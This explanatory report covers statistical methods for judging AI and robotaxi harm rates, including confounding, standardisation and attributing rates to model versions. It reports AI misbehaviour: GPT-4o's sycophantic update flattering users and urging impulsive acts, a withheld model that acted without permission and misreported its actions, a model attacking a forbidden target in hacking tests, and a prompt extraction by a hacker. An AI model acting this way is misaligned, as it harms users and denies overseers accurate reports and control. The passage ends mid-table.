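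Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts, rather than a statistical model, should interpret the reports. In the California cases, they identified three turning points: Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. Their conclusion is plausible, but this is a weak test of it because they already knew the industry's history. As they recognise, the turning points also mark changes in how many cars were on the road, so these points do not show whether driving became safer per mile.

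Their second case, deepfakes, has no official count to check against and needs a stand-in for exposure. They use "stars", which are users' bookmarks on the code-sharing site GitHub, for eight popular deepfake tools, and give older stars less weight. After adjusting for this index and for media attention, they find that reported incidents rose to a higher level in March 2022 and stayed there for 43 months.

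GitHub stars measure interest among GitHub users. They do not count fake videos, the people who saw them, or the people who use commercial apps. The finding held when Abraham and colleagues changed how quickly they discounted older stars, but every version of that check still relied on stars. The researchers describe the result as a relationship between reporting and the availability of tools, not as risk per exposure.

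### Disproportionate reporting

Drug regulators have lacked a denominator for decades. Doctors, patients and manufacturers send them reports of suspected side effects, but nobody reports the people who took a drug without trouble. The US regulator, the FDA, warns that the reports in its database cannot be used to estimate how often an event occurs.

Regulators look instead for *disproportionate reporting*. They ask whether a particular side effect makes up a larger share of the reports about one drug than of the reports about all others. Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, explain the usual calculations. Applied to chatbots, with invented numbers, the counts might be:

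| Reports about | Encouraging self-harm | All other harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot X | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| All other chatbots | 40 | 760 | 800 |

Self-harm makes up 15% of the reports about Chatbot X and 5% of the reports about the others. The *proportional reporting ratio* is one share divided by the other:

(30 ÷ 200) ÷ (40 ÷ 800) = 15% ÷ 5% = 3

A common rule flags a pair for investigation when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and a statistical test suggests that chance is an unlikely explanation. Chatbot X meets all three conditions. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) recommends reporting how strong and how certain the signal is, as well as whether it was flagged. Two pairs might both have an estimated strength of 1.5, but with a plausible range of 1.05 to 4.95 for the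 first and 1.45 to 1.65 for the second. A yes-or-no flag would treat them the same, although the second estimate is much more reliable.

The method works without exposure data because exposure cancels out of the share. With ten times as many users, Chatbot X would have about 300 self-harm reports and 1,700 others, and the share would still be 15%. A general reluctance to report also cancels out, as long as it reduces reports of every kind of harm by the same proportion.

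Because of the same cancellation, the ratio cannot show how dangerous a product is overall. A chatbot that caused every kind of harm three times as often would have three times as many reports of each kind and the same ratio. The ratio can also rise when a product becomes safer. If the developer of Chatbot X halved all the other harms, self-harm would make up 30 of 115 reports, or 26%, and the ratio would rise from 3 to 5.2 with no additional cases of self-harm.

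Publicity about one product can distort the results for others in either direction. After the cholesterol drug cerivastatin left the market, reports of severe muscle damage also increased for other drugs in its class. A lawsuit over one chatbot and a suicide could prompt reports of similar harm from other chatbots. Publicity can also hide a problem. Suppose 60 more self-harm reports arrive about a notorious companion app in the "all other chatbots" row. Self-harm then makes up 100 of that row's 860 reports, and Chatbot X's ratio falls from 3 to 1.3, below the usual threshold, although nothing about Chatbot X has changed. Drug researchers call this *masking*, and check for it by repeating the analysis without the product they suspect of causing it.

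For these reasons, Cutroneo and colleagues treat a high ratio as a reason to read the individual reports closely. Such a ratio does not establish that a drug caused the event or estimate the risk, and they advise against using it to rank drugs by safety. Yet a review of 100 published analyses found that many overstated the evidence for causation or compared the safety of different drugs.

The method works best for rare events that drugs often cause, such as certain dangerous heart rhythms, and poorly for common ones such as heart attacks, which people are less likely to blame on a drug. It should therefore work better for harms that seldom occur without AI, such as an agent deleting a company's files, than for suicide or delusions. Reports must also name the product, and attributing harm to a version or configuration would require them to name that too.

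### When shares of use are enough

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) works out what reports can establish when each group's share of use is known but the total amount of use is not. It covers databases where people report their own experiences with one particular system, not catalogues of news stories. The method is meant to identify groups of people who suffer more harm than average, but the algebra would also work for model versions or operators.

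Suppose one version handles 20% of a product's conversations and accounts for 35% of the reports. It is over-represented by a factor of 35 ÷ 20 = 1.75. Either its harm rate is above average, or harm from it is more likely to lead to a report, or both:

over-representation = relative harm rate × relative tendency to report

If the analyst can argue that the tendency to report is at most 1.25 times the average, the version's harm rate must be at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. The calculation doesn't use the total number of conversations, so a developer could publish each version's share of use without revealing how many people use the product.

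The result is reliable only if the limit on reporting is accurate, and that limit cannot be estimated from the reports alone. Dai and colleagues tested their approach on vaccine side effects and mortgage decisions, and it identified groups that earlier work had found to suffer more harm. A newly released model version may be harder to assess. If news coverage made its users three times as likely as others to report a problem, the lower limit would be 1.75 ÷ 3, or about 0.6, and the version could be safer than average.

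## How do differences in use distort comparisons of harm rates?

A version's share of use shows how many conversations it handled but not what they were about, and some kinds of conversation go wrong far more often than others. *Confounding* is a false or distorted comparison caused by some other difference between the groups that affects harm. In *confounding by exposure*, the groups differ in the kind of use, such as the topics users bring to a chatbot or the roads a car drives on.

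In an invented example, people use a chatbot for coding and for personal matters. Version B causes 20% less harm than Version A in both uses, but a larger share of its conversations are personal.

| | Harm per 10,000 coding chats | Harm per 10,000 personal chats | Mix of coding and personal | Harm per 10,000 chats overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 1 | 50 | 90% / 10% | 5.9 |
| Version B | 0.8 | 40 | 60% / 40% | 16.5 |

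The overall rates are averages, weighted by the mix:

Version A: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.9

Version B: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 40 = 16.5

B's overall harm rate is 2.8 times A's, yet any user who switched from A to B and kept asking about the same things would face less risk. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

### Standardisation

*Standardisation* means recalculating rates as if every group had the same mix of users or tasks. With A's mix, B's rate would be:

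0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 40 = 4.7

That is 20% below A's 5.9, as it should be. The calculation also splits the gap between the raw rates into two parts. B's better behaviour lowers the rate by 1.2, from 5.9 to 4.7, and its riskier mix of conversations raises it by 11.8, from 4.7 to 16.5.

With B's mix of uses, A's rate would be 20.6 and B's would be 16.5, again a 20% difference. The mix doesn't affect this difference because B's rate is 20% lower for both kinds of chat. But suppose a Version C causes 3 harms per 10,000 coding chats and 40 per 10,000 personal chats. C's rate is worse than A's with A's mix (6.7 against 5.9) but better with B's mix (17.8 against 20.6). Between these two versions, a software company should therefore prefer A and a counselling service should prefer C. Publishing a separate rate for each kind of use would be more useful than any single standardised figure, because each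 customer could then work out the better version from its own expected mix.

Standardisation needs enough data in every category. If a version has handled only 2,000 personal chats and eight caused harm, its observed rate is 40 per 10,000, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17 to 79. Standardisation also corrects only for differences that the categories capture. If B's personal chats are about divorce and A's are about birthday presents, grouping them all as "personal" will not correct for that difference.

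### Claude conversations by topic

Real conversations vary by topic about as much as those in the invented example. Sharma and colleagues looked for three kinds of potential harm in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. In *reality distortion*, Claude might lead a user towards false beliefs, for instance by confirming a delusion. In *value judgment distortion*, the user leaves moral judgments to Claude, and in *action distortion*, the user lets Claude script important decisions.

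A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out conversations irrelevant to these questions. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale. The screening dropped just over 10% of the conversations with moderate or severe potential, or with warning signs such as dependence on Claude, so the rates are probably somewhat too low.

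Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Anthropic puts severe value judgment distortion at about 1 in 2,100 and severe action distortion at 1 in 6,000. Signs that a user had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that a user had taken a distorted action in 0.018%.

The differences between topics were much larger. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind (a chart in Anthropic's summary shows a figure closer to 9.5%). The figure was about 5% for healthcare and for society and culture, and under 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

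When harm rates differ widely between topics, a small change in what people talk about can look like a change in the model. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's conversations concern relationships and have a harm rate of 8%, while all the others have a rate of 1%. The overall rate is 1.35%. If relationship conversations grow to 10% of the total, the overall rate rises to 1.7%, an increase of about a quarter, even though the model's weights are the same.

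Correcting for topic is also more complicated in practice than in the example. The shares of the five most common topics in Anthropic's chart add up to about 135%, so one conversation can belong to several topics. An analyst would have to assign each conversation to a single topic or treat each combination of topics as its own category. Only about 60% of the conversations used Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the 0.076% is a rate for the users and mix of versions on Claude.ai in one week of December, not for any one set of weights.

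### A rise with several possible causes

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so to look further back, Sharma and colleagues used conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They sampled more than 500,000 of these from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over that period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

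Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 at about the time of the sharp rise, so the new weights could explain it. Sharma and colleagues considered several other explanations.

The six riskiest topics became more common, but the harm rate also rose within them, so a shift between topics cannot explain the whole increase. A shift in the kinds of requests within each topic still could. For example, "Relationships" covers both help with a wedding toast and advice on leaving a husband, and the balance between such requests may have changed.

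They also point out that the rise took several months, whereas a change of model alone should have produced a jump on release. This argument assumes that users moved to the new models quickly. If they moved gradually, a difference between versions would also produce a gradual rise. Plotting the trend separately for each version would help distinguish these explanations.

Users may also have begun to rate different kinds of conversations. As models improve, fewer people complain about basic failures, so everything else makes up a larger share of the ratings. Suppose that users rate 1,000 conversations a month, of which 400 are complaints about failures and 50 are potentially harmful in Sharma and colleagues' sense. If the complaints fall to 100 and nothing else changes, the 50 conversations rise from 5% of the ratings to about 7%. This could also happen within each topic, so the increase within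 risky topics does not rule it out.

Signs of vulnerability also became more common among users in the rated conversations. Users may have become more vulnerable, though Sharma and colleagues think such a steady trend is unlikely in the population at large. Users may instead have become more willing to disclose their troubles, or people who were more vulnerable may have started leaving ratings.

Anthropic reports that sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, has declined across its model generations. Sycophantic agreement was the most common route to reality distortion, so the decline is some evidence against the view that the newer weights were simply worse. It is not conclusive, because harm can arise in other ways, such as when a model writes a user's every message to a partner. Sharma and colleagues could not identify a single cause of the rise, and state that their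 data do not support attributing it to any model version. That seems right, but the data do not rule out the new versions as a cause either.

### Users in crisis, choice of version and ratings

Many people turn to a chatbot because something is already wrong, which can make the chatbot look more harmful than it is. Medicine calls this problem *confounding by indication*. People who take a heart drug have more heart attacks than people who don't, because doctors prescribe it to patients with heart disease. Similarly, a chatbot with a deserved reputation for emotional support could attract people in crisis and have more suicides among its users than a worse chatbot. In the December sample, about 1 conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, and potentially harmful conversations were more common where those signs were stronger. Two products with the same weights could therefore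 have quite different harm rates if one attracted more vulnerable users.

Users may also choose their version, and those who choose a model for its warm personality probably differ from those who choose one for coding. Sharma and colleagues expect rates to vary between providers partly for this reason.

Sometimes the developer chooses which model handles a conversation, and the distortion can be extreme. OpenAI, for example, has begun sending sensitive conversations to safer models. Suppose that a product handles a million conversations, of which 1,000 are sensitive, and that models fail only in sensitive ones. The safer model fails in 2% of sensitive conversations and the ordinary model in 5%.

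| | All conversations | Sensitive conversations | Failures | Failures per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer model | 100,000 | 900 | 18 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary model | 900,000 | 100 | 5 | 0.06 |

The safer model's overall rate is more than 30 times the ordinary model's, and the gap widens as the router works better. In this case, the developer can correct for the difference in use by comparing failures per sensitive conversation. This requires a record of which conversations the router considered sensitive, regardless of which model answered them.

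User ratings also distort comparisons, because users often like the conversations that might harm them. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a thumbs up more often than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings fell below average only for conversations with signs of distorted actions or value judgments, which often included regret. If a developer counted thumbs-down ratings as harm events, a version that flattered users more could appear safer.

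### Comparable data on driving

Automated driving is the best-measured example of dealing with these distortions, because analysts can often split both crashes and miles by place and road. However, regulators and companies collected much of the data for other purposes. California used to publish *disengagement* reports, which counted how often a test car's software gave up control or its human driver took over. The state's motor vehicle department describes them as records of each company's activity and did not intend them for comparing companies.

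Lin and colleagues argue that data can be accurate and useful for monitoring but still not support a comparison. They identify five ways the data can fail to match the claim, each illustrated by a driving example in the table.

| Mismatch | What goes wrong | Example from driving |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | The event counted is a poor measure of safety | A cautious test driver takes over early, which adds a disengagement and prevents a crash |
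| Exposure | Counts have no suitable denominator | Federal crash reports do not include total mileage |
| Domain | The systems work in different conditions | One company tests downtown and another in quiet suburbs |
| Capture | Some events are more likely to be recorded than others | Robotaxi companies report slight scrapes that human drivers never mention |
| Governance | Whoever has the best data has an interest in the result | Waymo publishes its own mileage and its staff helped develop the benchmarks |

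They propose an "evaluation contract", in which the evaluator starts from the claim and specifies the evidence the claim would need: the event, the exposure, the conditions, how the data arise and the comparison group. They have not yet tried it, and it would not supply missing data. It may be most useful before a system is deployed, when a developer can still decide to record things that nobody could reconstruct later.

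### Places and roads

Human crash rates vary so much by city and type of road that a national average is a poor benchmark. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) used police records from 2023 to calculate separate rates for freeways (motorways) and surface streets (all other roads). On freeways, human drivers were in 0.7 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 2.4 in Atlanta. Across the US, deaths per mile were 2.7 times higher on surface streets than on freeways. A robotaxi company that added freeway miles to its total but kept a benchmark for surface streets would therefore look safer even if its driving had not improved.

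The researchers work for Waymo, which uses local benchmarks for its results. Its latest figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026. The table gives Waymo's injury crashes per million miles alongside the human benchmark for each area. Multiplying an area's benchmark by Waymo's mileage there gives the number of injury crashes expected if human drivers had driven the same distance.

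| Area | Waymo's miles (millions) | Human rate | Crashes expected of humans | Waymo's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1.95 | 180 | 0.56 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 6.71 | 553 | 0.67 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 2.49 | 167 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.25 | 68 | 0.52 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 6.44 | 56 | 0.81 |
| All | 271.3 | 3.77 | 1,024 | 0.67 |

The overall human rate of 3.77 is a standardised rate, the rate human drivers would have if they divided their miles between the five areas as Waymo does. Waymo had 841 fewer injury crashes than the 1,024 expected, a reduction of 82%. It had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the expected total of about 58. When Waymo announced the results in September 2026, it said at least 841 people had avoided injury, assuming that each avoided crash would have hurt at least one person.

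Comparing raw rates between companies could easily give the wrong answer. Suppose one company operates only in San Francisco and has 3 injury crashes per million miles, and another operates only in Phoenix and has 2.5. The second company has the lower rate, but it would be 28% higher than the rate for local human drivers, while the first company's would be 55% lower.

Waymo also adjusts for location within each area, because crashes are more common in dense districts, where its cars do much of their driving. It does not adjust for time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. If Waymo's cars do more of their driving late at night than human drivers do, when crash rates are higher, the benchmark is too low and the comparison is unfair to Waymo.

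San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but more than half of the crashes expected of human drivers, so the overall result depends heavily on the human benchmark for that city. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. Its human rates for injury crashes are 1.33 per million miles in Phoenix and 1.27 in San Francisco, while Waymo's benchmarks for human drivers are 1.95 and 6.71.

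Part of the gap arises because Waymo raises its injury benchmark to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Dividing the independent figures by 0.68 makes the same correction. It raises the Phoenix rate to 1.96, almost exactly Waymo's benchmark, but the San Francisco rate to only 1.87, less than a third of Waymo's. This is probably because Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the busy streets its cars use. Waymo's approach is the closer match if its adjustment for location is accurate. With the lower San Francisco benchmark, Waymo's overall reduction would be about 71% instead of 82%, so how finely the analyst matches locations affects the size of the benefit but not its direction.

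### What counts as a crash

Differences in what counts as a crash can distort a comparison even more than differences in where the cars drive. During the years that Teoh and colleagues studied, robotaxi companies had to report almost any contact to the federal regulator, while human drivers often report nothing after a minor bump. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Across all companies, they judged 78% of 736 crashes too minor to report.

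For Waymo's driverless cars, 64 of 372 crashes passed the test, or 1.28 per million miles. The human rate was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower. Counting all 372 would have given about 7.4 per million miles, 83% higher than the human rate. The judgments were subjective, but the researchers counted every "maybe" as a yes, which raises Waymo's rate.

Comparisons can also mislead when the rates count different things. US police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi company counts how often its own cars crash, so the second figure is the fair comparison. Using the first would make the robotaxis look about 80% worse than they are.

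Some fields in the reports also mean different things for different companies. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared the types of crash that automated and human-driven cars have, which requires no mileage data but cannot show which cars crash more often. Jang found that when a car has no human driver, Waymo enters "none" as the operator type, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Selecting "none" in the 2021–2024 data therefore gives 455 Waymo crashes and one other. An analyst who used this field to compare driverless cars with supervised ones would mostly be comparing Waymo with its competitors.

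Using towing to measure crash severity creates a similar problem. Across the full set of reports, the automated car was the only one towed in 791 crashes, while the other party's vehicle was towed in 159. Damage alone would not explain this difference, because automated cars are usually the ones hit, often while standing still. Companies tow a car whenever it can't resume driving itself, so towing is a poor measure of how serious their crashes are.

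### Driver assistance on freeways

Driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a human supervises, are harder to evaluate than driverless cars because the driver decides when to switch them on. For years, Tesla published crash rates for miles driven on Autopilot, its assistance system, and for miles that Tesla owners drove themselves. In the data from July 2018 to March 2021, the crash rate on Autopilot was 43% lower.

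Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, asked how much of that was due to the roads. In a study that tracked a small group of cars, mostly Teslas, 93% of the miles on Autopilot were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 miles per hour, compared with 30% of the miles without it. Goodall treated these roads as freeways. A larger national study of ordinary drivers had found about 2.01 times as many crashes per mile on other roads as on freeways. Setting the freeway rate at 1, each mix of roads would produce the following rates if Autopilot had no effect at all:

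with Autopilot: 0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × 2.01 = 1.07

without Autopilot: 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 2.01 = 1.71

The first is 37% lower than the second, so the roads could account for most of the apparent benefit. After adjustment, Goodall estimates that the crash rate on Autopilot was 10% lower.

That 10% is much less certain than it looks because it depends on the figure of 2.01, which Goodall took from crashes that were severe or bad enough to report to the police. Tesla instead counted crashes in which an airbag or another active restraint deployed. In the national study, crashes with airbag deployments were slightly *less* common per mile off freeways than on them, though that finding rests on only about nine crashes.

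Tesla's more recent baseline implies a much larger ratio, 2.97. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, a critique of the company's newer figures, the safety engineer Philip Koopman notes that it is unclear which roads Tesla counts as highways. Interstates are among the safest roads in the US and some state highways are among the most dangerous, so a comparison that groups them together can still be badly unfair. The table repeats the simple calculation with each ratio.

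| Crashes per mile off freeways ÷ on freeways | Where the ratio comes from | Autopilot's crash rate after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Crashes with airbags in the national study | 47% lower |
| 2.01 | Severe and police-reportable crashes in the same study | 9% lower |
| 2.97 | Tesla's newer baseline | 19% higher |

The published rates therefore could not show whether Autopilot made driving safer. Crash counts and miles driven on each type of road, with and without Autopilot, would have done much to answer that question.

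Tesla argues that comparisons within its own fleet are the most direct and statistically valid kind for FSD (Supervised), a more capable system that still needs a watchful driver, because all the cars record data in the same way. Comparing Teslas with Teslas does remove differences in vehicles and recording, and some of the differences in drivers. Goodall estimated that adjusting for the age of Tesla owners would raise their reported crash rates by 11% in a comparison with the general public. But comparing cars within the same fleet doesn't correct for drivers' choices about when to switch the system on. If drivers take over in heavy rain or at confusing junctions, the hardest miles count as manual driving.

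### When to leave the mix alone

Adjustment is a mistake when it removes part of the effect the analyst wants to measure. In the example at the start, 40% of Version B's conversations were personal, compared with 10% of Version A's. If the developer launched B in a companionship app and this caused the difference, it has nothing to do with B's weights, and standardising is right. But if A's users switched to B, found it warmer and began to confide in it, the extra personal conversations and the harms that occur in them are effects of the new version.

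Both figures are correct in that case, but they measure different things. The standardised rate of 4.7 shows that B handles any given conversation more safely than A, which is what an engineer working on B's replies needs to know. Someone deciding whether to release B needs the raw rate of 16.5, which shows that the switch to B nearly tripled the harm per conversation. A company that published only the standardised rate could make a product that draws people into risky conversations look like an improvement.

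Even the raw rate can miss part of the effect. If B also led people to chat twice as often, harm per conversation would be unchanged but harm per user would double, to 5.6 times A's level. But some of those users might otherwise have taken their problems to a worse chatbot, or to nobody, so a full account would include what happened to them elsewhere.

A useful rule is to adjust for characteristics people had before they used the product, such as age or an existing illness, and to be wary of adjusting for anything the product could have changed, such as topic, conversation length or willingness to disclose distress. If a flattering model keeps people talking for hours, comparing only conversations of equal length would hide one way it does harm.

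Sharma and colleagues suggest that new releases may change who uses Claude, who leaves ratings and how people behave in conversation. Some of the growth in risky topics could therefore have contributed to the higher harm rate independently of the models, while some could be an effect of the models themselves. Past conversations alone may not show how much of the growth is due to the models. If a developer assigns versions to users at random, however, any later difference in what the groups talk about is an effect of the version, apart from chance.

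Comparisons of driverless and human-driven cars have the same problem, because driverless cars sometimes travel empty. Teoh and colleagues found that about half of the Waymo cars in the police-reportable crashes they studied had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap between automated and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that cause an injury. Excluding empty cars gives a better estimate of the risk to a passenger, although trips with passengers may also differ in route, time and speed.

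A city deciding whether to allow robotaxis should include empty cars in the comparison, because avoiding injuries by having nobody in the car is a real benefit. Teoh and colleagues add that robotaxis could reduce or reverse this benefit by putting more traffic on the road. A rate per mile would not show that, because the extra traffic would increase both the number of crashes and the number of miles.

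## When can a harm rate be attributed to a model version?

Attributing a harm rate to a model version means claiming that different weights would have produced a different rate, with everything else equal. Suppose a chatbot's harm rate halves in the month after its developer installs a new version. To attribute the drop to the new weights, an analyst needs to know which version wrote each reply. The two versions must have received comparable inputs, or the analyst must have standardised the rates for the difference. The rest of the product, including the system prompt, filters and router, must have stayed the same. Whoever judged the replies must have applied the same standard before and after the change.

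### Identifying the version

The first condition can be hard to meet because product names don't reliably identify a model's weights. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, each involving further training and all released under the same name. A complaint that mentions only "GPT-4o" could therefore concern any of at least six sets of weights. OpenAI expected the April 2025 update to be subtle and did not announce it proactively, so users had little reason to note the date.

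Separate test results for each update make it easier to attribute a harm rate to a model version. In September 2026, OpenAI added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). (A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards.) About two weeks later, it published a new card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), for an update to both models. The names stayed the same, so a harm report still needs a date to identify the version. Even the cards can mix versions. OpenAI warns that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch.

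Two model names can also refer to the same weights. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's system card, describes the two as the same model, with extra classifiers (filters that look for dangerous content) on Fable. If Fable had a lower harm rate than Mythos among similar users, the weights could not explain the difference.

Automatic routing can change the version in the middle of a task. When Claude Fable 5 classified a question as too close to cybersecurity or biology, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how testers scored these answers. Artificial Analysis counted them as part of Fable's score. Vals AI published one score that included them and another that treated every refusal as a failure. In a test of long tasks called Agents' Last Exam, Fable refused about 35% of the tasks. The switch appeared in a separate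 log entry, not in the reply, so a tester who kept only the replies would have attributed the older model's work to Fable.

Leaving out the switched tasks would test Fable on an easier set than a model that had to answer every task. The blended figure is still a valid rate for the product.

### Judging replies by one standard

A change in measurement can look like a change in the model. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra. Early in the afternoon of launch day, the page listed hallucination rates (how often a model makes factual errors) of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Three hours later, it listed 2% and 9.4%. Astra's reported advantage had grown from 66% fewer errors to 79% fewer, much too quickly for retraining to explain. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that users could make meaningful comparisons.

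OpenAI corrected the mistake in both models' figures together. Comparing a new model's score with one from an old report is riskier, and OpenAI advises against it because its policies, graders and test sets change over time. It is safer to keep the old version's replies, or the old version itself, and evaluate both versions on the current test.

### OpenAI's October 2025 comparison

The 3 October update to GPT-5 shows how hard it is to meet all the conditions at once. To support its claim that the update improved replies, OpenAI estimated how replies had changed in real traffic, asked clinicians to judge replies to difficult conversations, and ran automated tests on challenge sets of more than 1,000 conversations each.

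| | Fall in undesired replies in real traffic | Fewer undesired answers, according to clinicians | Automated test: share of replies that complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Compared with** | GPT-5 of 15 August | GPT-4o | GPT-5 of 15 August |
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% | 39% (677 responses) | 27% → 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% (630 responses) | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% (507 responses) | 50% → 97% |

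When the last column is converted into failures, for easier comparison with the others, the reductions are 89% for mental-health emergencies, 61% for self-harm and 94% for emotional reliance. The clinicians found much smaller reductions, but the results don't conflict, because the clinicians used an older model as their baseline. The two columns can't be put on one scale without the clinicians' assessment of the August GPT-5.

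The automated tests come closest to isolating the effect of the weights, because the same grader scored both versions on the same conversations. But they measure only whether the October version follows OpenAI's rules more often on cases chosen for their difficulty. Part of the gain may come from the model learning the standard that the grader applied, because OpenAI used its written guides to good and bad replies both to teach the model and to track its performance. The size of the gain also depends on the cases chosen. Failures fell by 61% on the challenge set in the table, but in OpenAI's separate tests of the same two versions, they fell by 47% when users expressed an intention to harm themselves and by 44% when users asked for instructions.

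OpenAI built the mental-health and emotional-reliance tests after the August version launched, using cases its existing models had handled badly, and then ran the August version on them. Such tests are a fair way to check whether those failures were fixed, but they leave plenty of room to show improvement and are less likely to include situations in which only the new version fails. The October version did not improve on every test. Its hallucination rate on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, rose from 49% to 52%.

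The clinicians instead judged whether the replies were better than GPT-4o's. Their judgment is valuable because it does not depend on an automated grader, but it is noisy, since pairs of clinicians agreed on only 71–77% of replies. This noise tends to make differences look smaller. For example, if each clinician misjudged 15% of replies at random, pairs would agree about 75% of the time. If the true share of bad replies then fell from 40% to 10%, a drop of three-quarters, the clinicians would report a fall from 43% to 22%, or about half. Some of the disagreement presumably reflects real differences of opinion, which no correction could remove.

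The real-traffic estimate is the most relevant to users and the hardest to attribute to the weights. Besides rerouting sensitive conversations, OpenAI expanded access to crisis hotlines and added break reminders in long sessions around the same time. For self-harm, it says the 65% fall followed both the improved model and additional safeguards.

In an invented example, the old default model fails in 10% of sensitive conversations and its replacement fails in 6%. If the router also starts sending half of these conversations to a third model that fails in 2%, the overall failure rate drops to 4%. Users see a 60% reduction in failures, but replacing the default model without changing the routing would have produced only a 40% reduction.

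All three kinds of evidence suggest that replies improved in these areas, and the automated tests make it very likely that the new weights contributed. They do not show that the weights caused a 65% fall in poor replies in real use. OpenAI could have estimated how much of the fall was due to the weights by running both versions on the same sample of real conversations, with the same prompt and safeguards.

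### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Six months earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn a version of GPT-4o within days of releasing it because it was noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI found that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI had only faint warning signs before release. Its automated tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, but none of the tests it used for release decisions measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, though several were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version while others kept the old one. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it largely because of that result.

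A randomised A/B test is one of the best ways to attribute a difference to a version, but it can detect only differences in what the developer measures. OpenAI's test measured user ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use, all of which can favour a flattering model. The test reliably compared how much people liked the two versions, but OpenAI treated it as evidence about whether the new one was good for them.

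The company finished the release on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday night it changed the system prompt, aiming to reduce much of the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its early explanation, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to training. It had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change rewarded the model for replies that users had given a thumbs up. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

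Fortune (2025) reported a rival explanation from a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator. Pliny claimed to have extracted the system prompt during the episode, compared it with the prompt after the rollback and found changes that could have caused the flattery. This is weak evidence that the prompt was the cause rather than the weights, because OpenAI had changed the prompt on Sunday as an emergency repair, so the two prompts would differ whatever the original cause. A better test would run both model versions with both prompts to see whether the flattery depended on the weights or the prompt. OpenAI's account includes no such test, and in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company promised to refine both training methods and system prompts.

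Rolling back the whole version was still the right remedy. The suspected causes were all in the training and seemed to act in combination, so OpenAI could not remove one of them from the finished model. Restoring the old weights undid them all without OpenAI having to work out how much each had contributed. The previous version also had a record in real use, unlike a new prompt written overnight. But users lost whatever the update had improved.

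None of this required a harm rate, and OpenAI did not publish one. The episode is good evidence that a new version can make a model's behaviour worse, but it does not show how many users were harmed.

OpenAI promised afterwards to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when user trials look good. In September 2026 it dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra, this time acting on the model version before the public had used it. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in tests the model sometimes went ahead without asking permission and failed to describe accurately what it had done.

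### Misbehaviour rates in the 2026 system cards

System cards now often give misbehaviour rates for each version. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol in many settings, and the size of the improvement varies widely between them.

| What the test counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on a forbidden target during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% | 100% |
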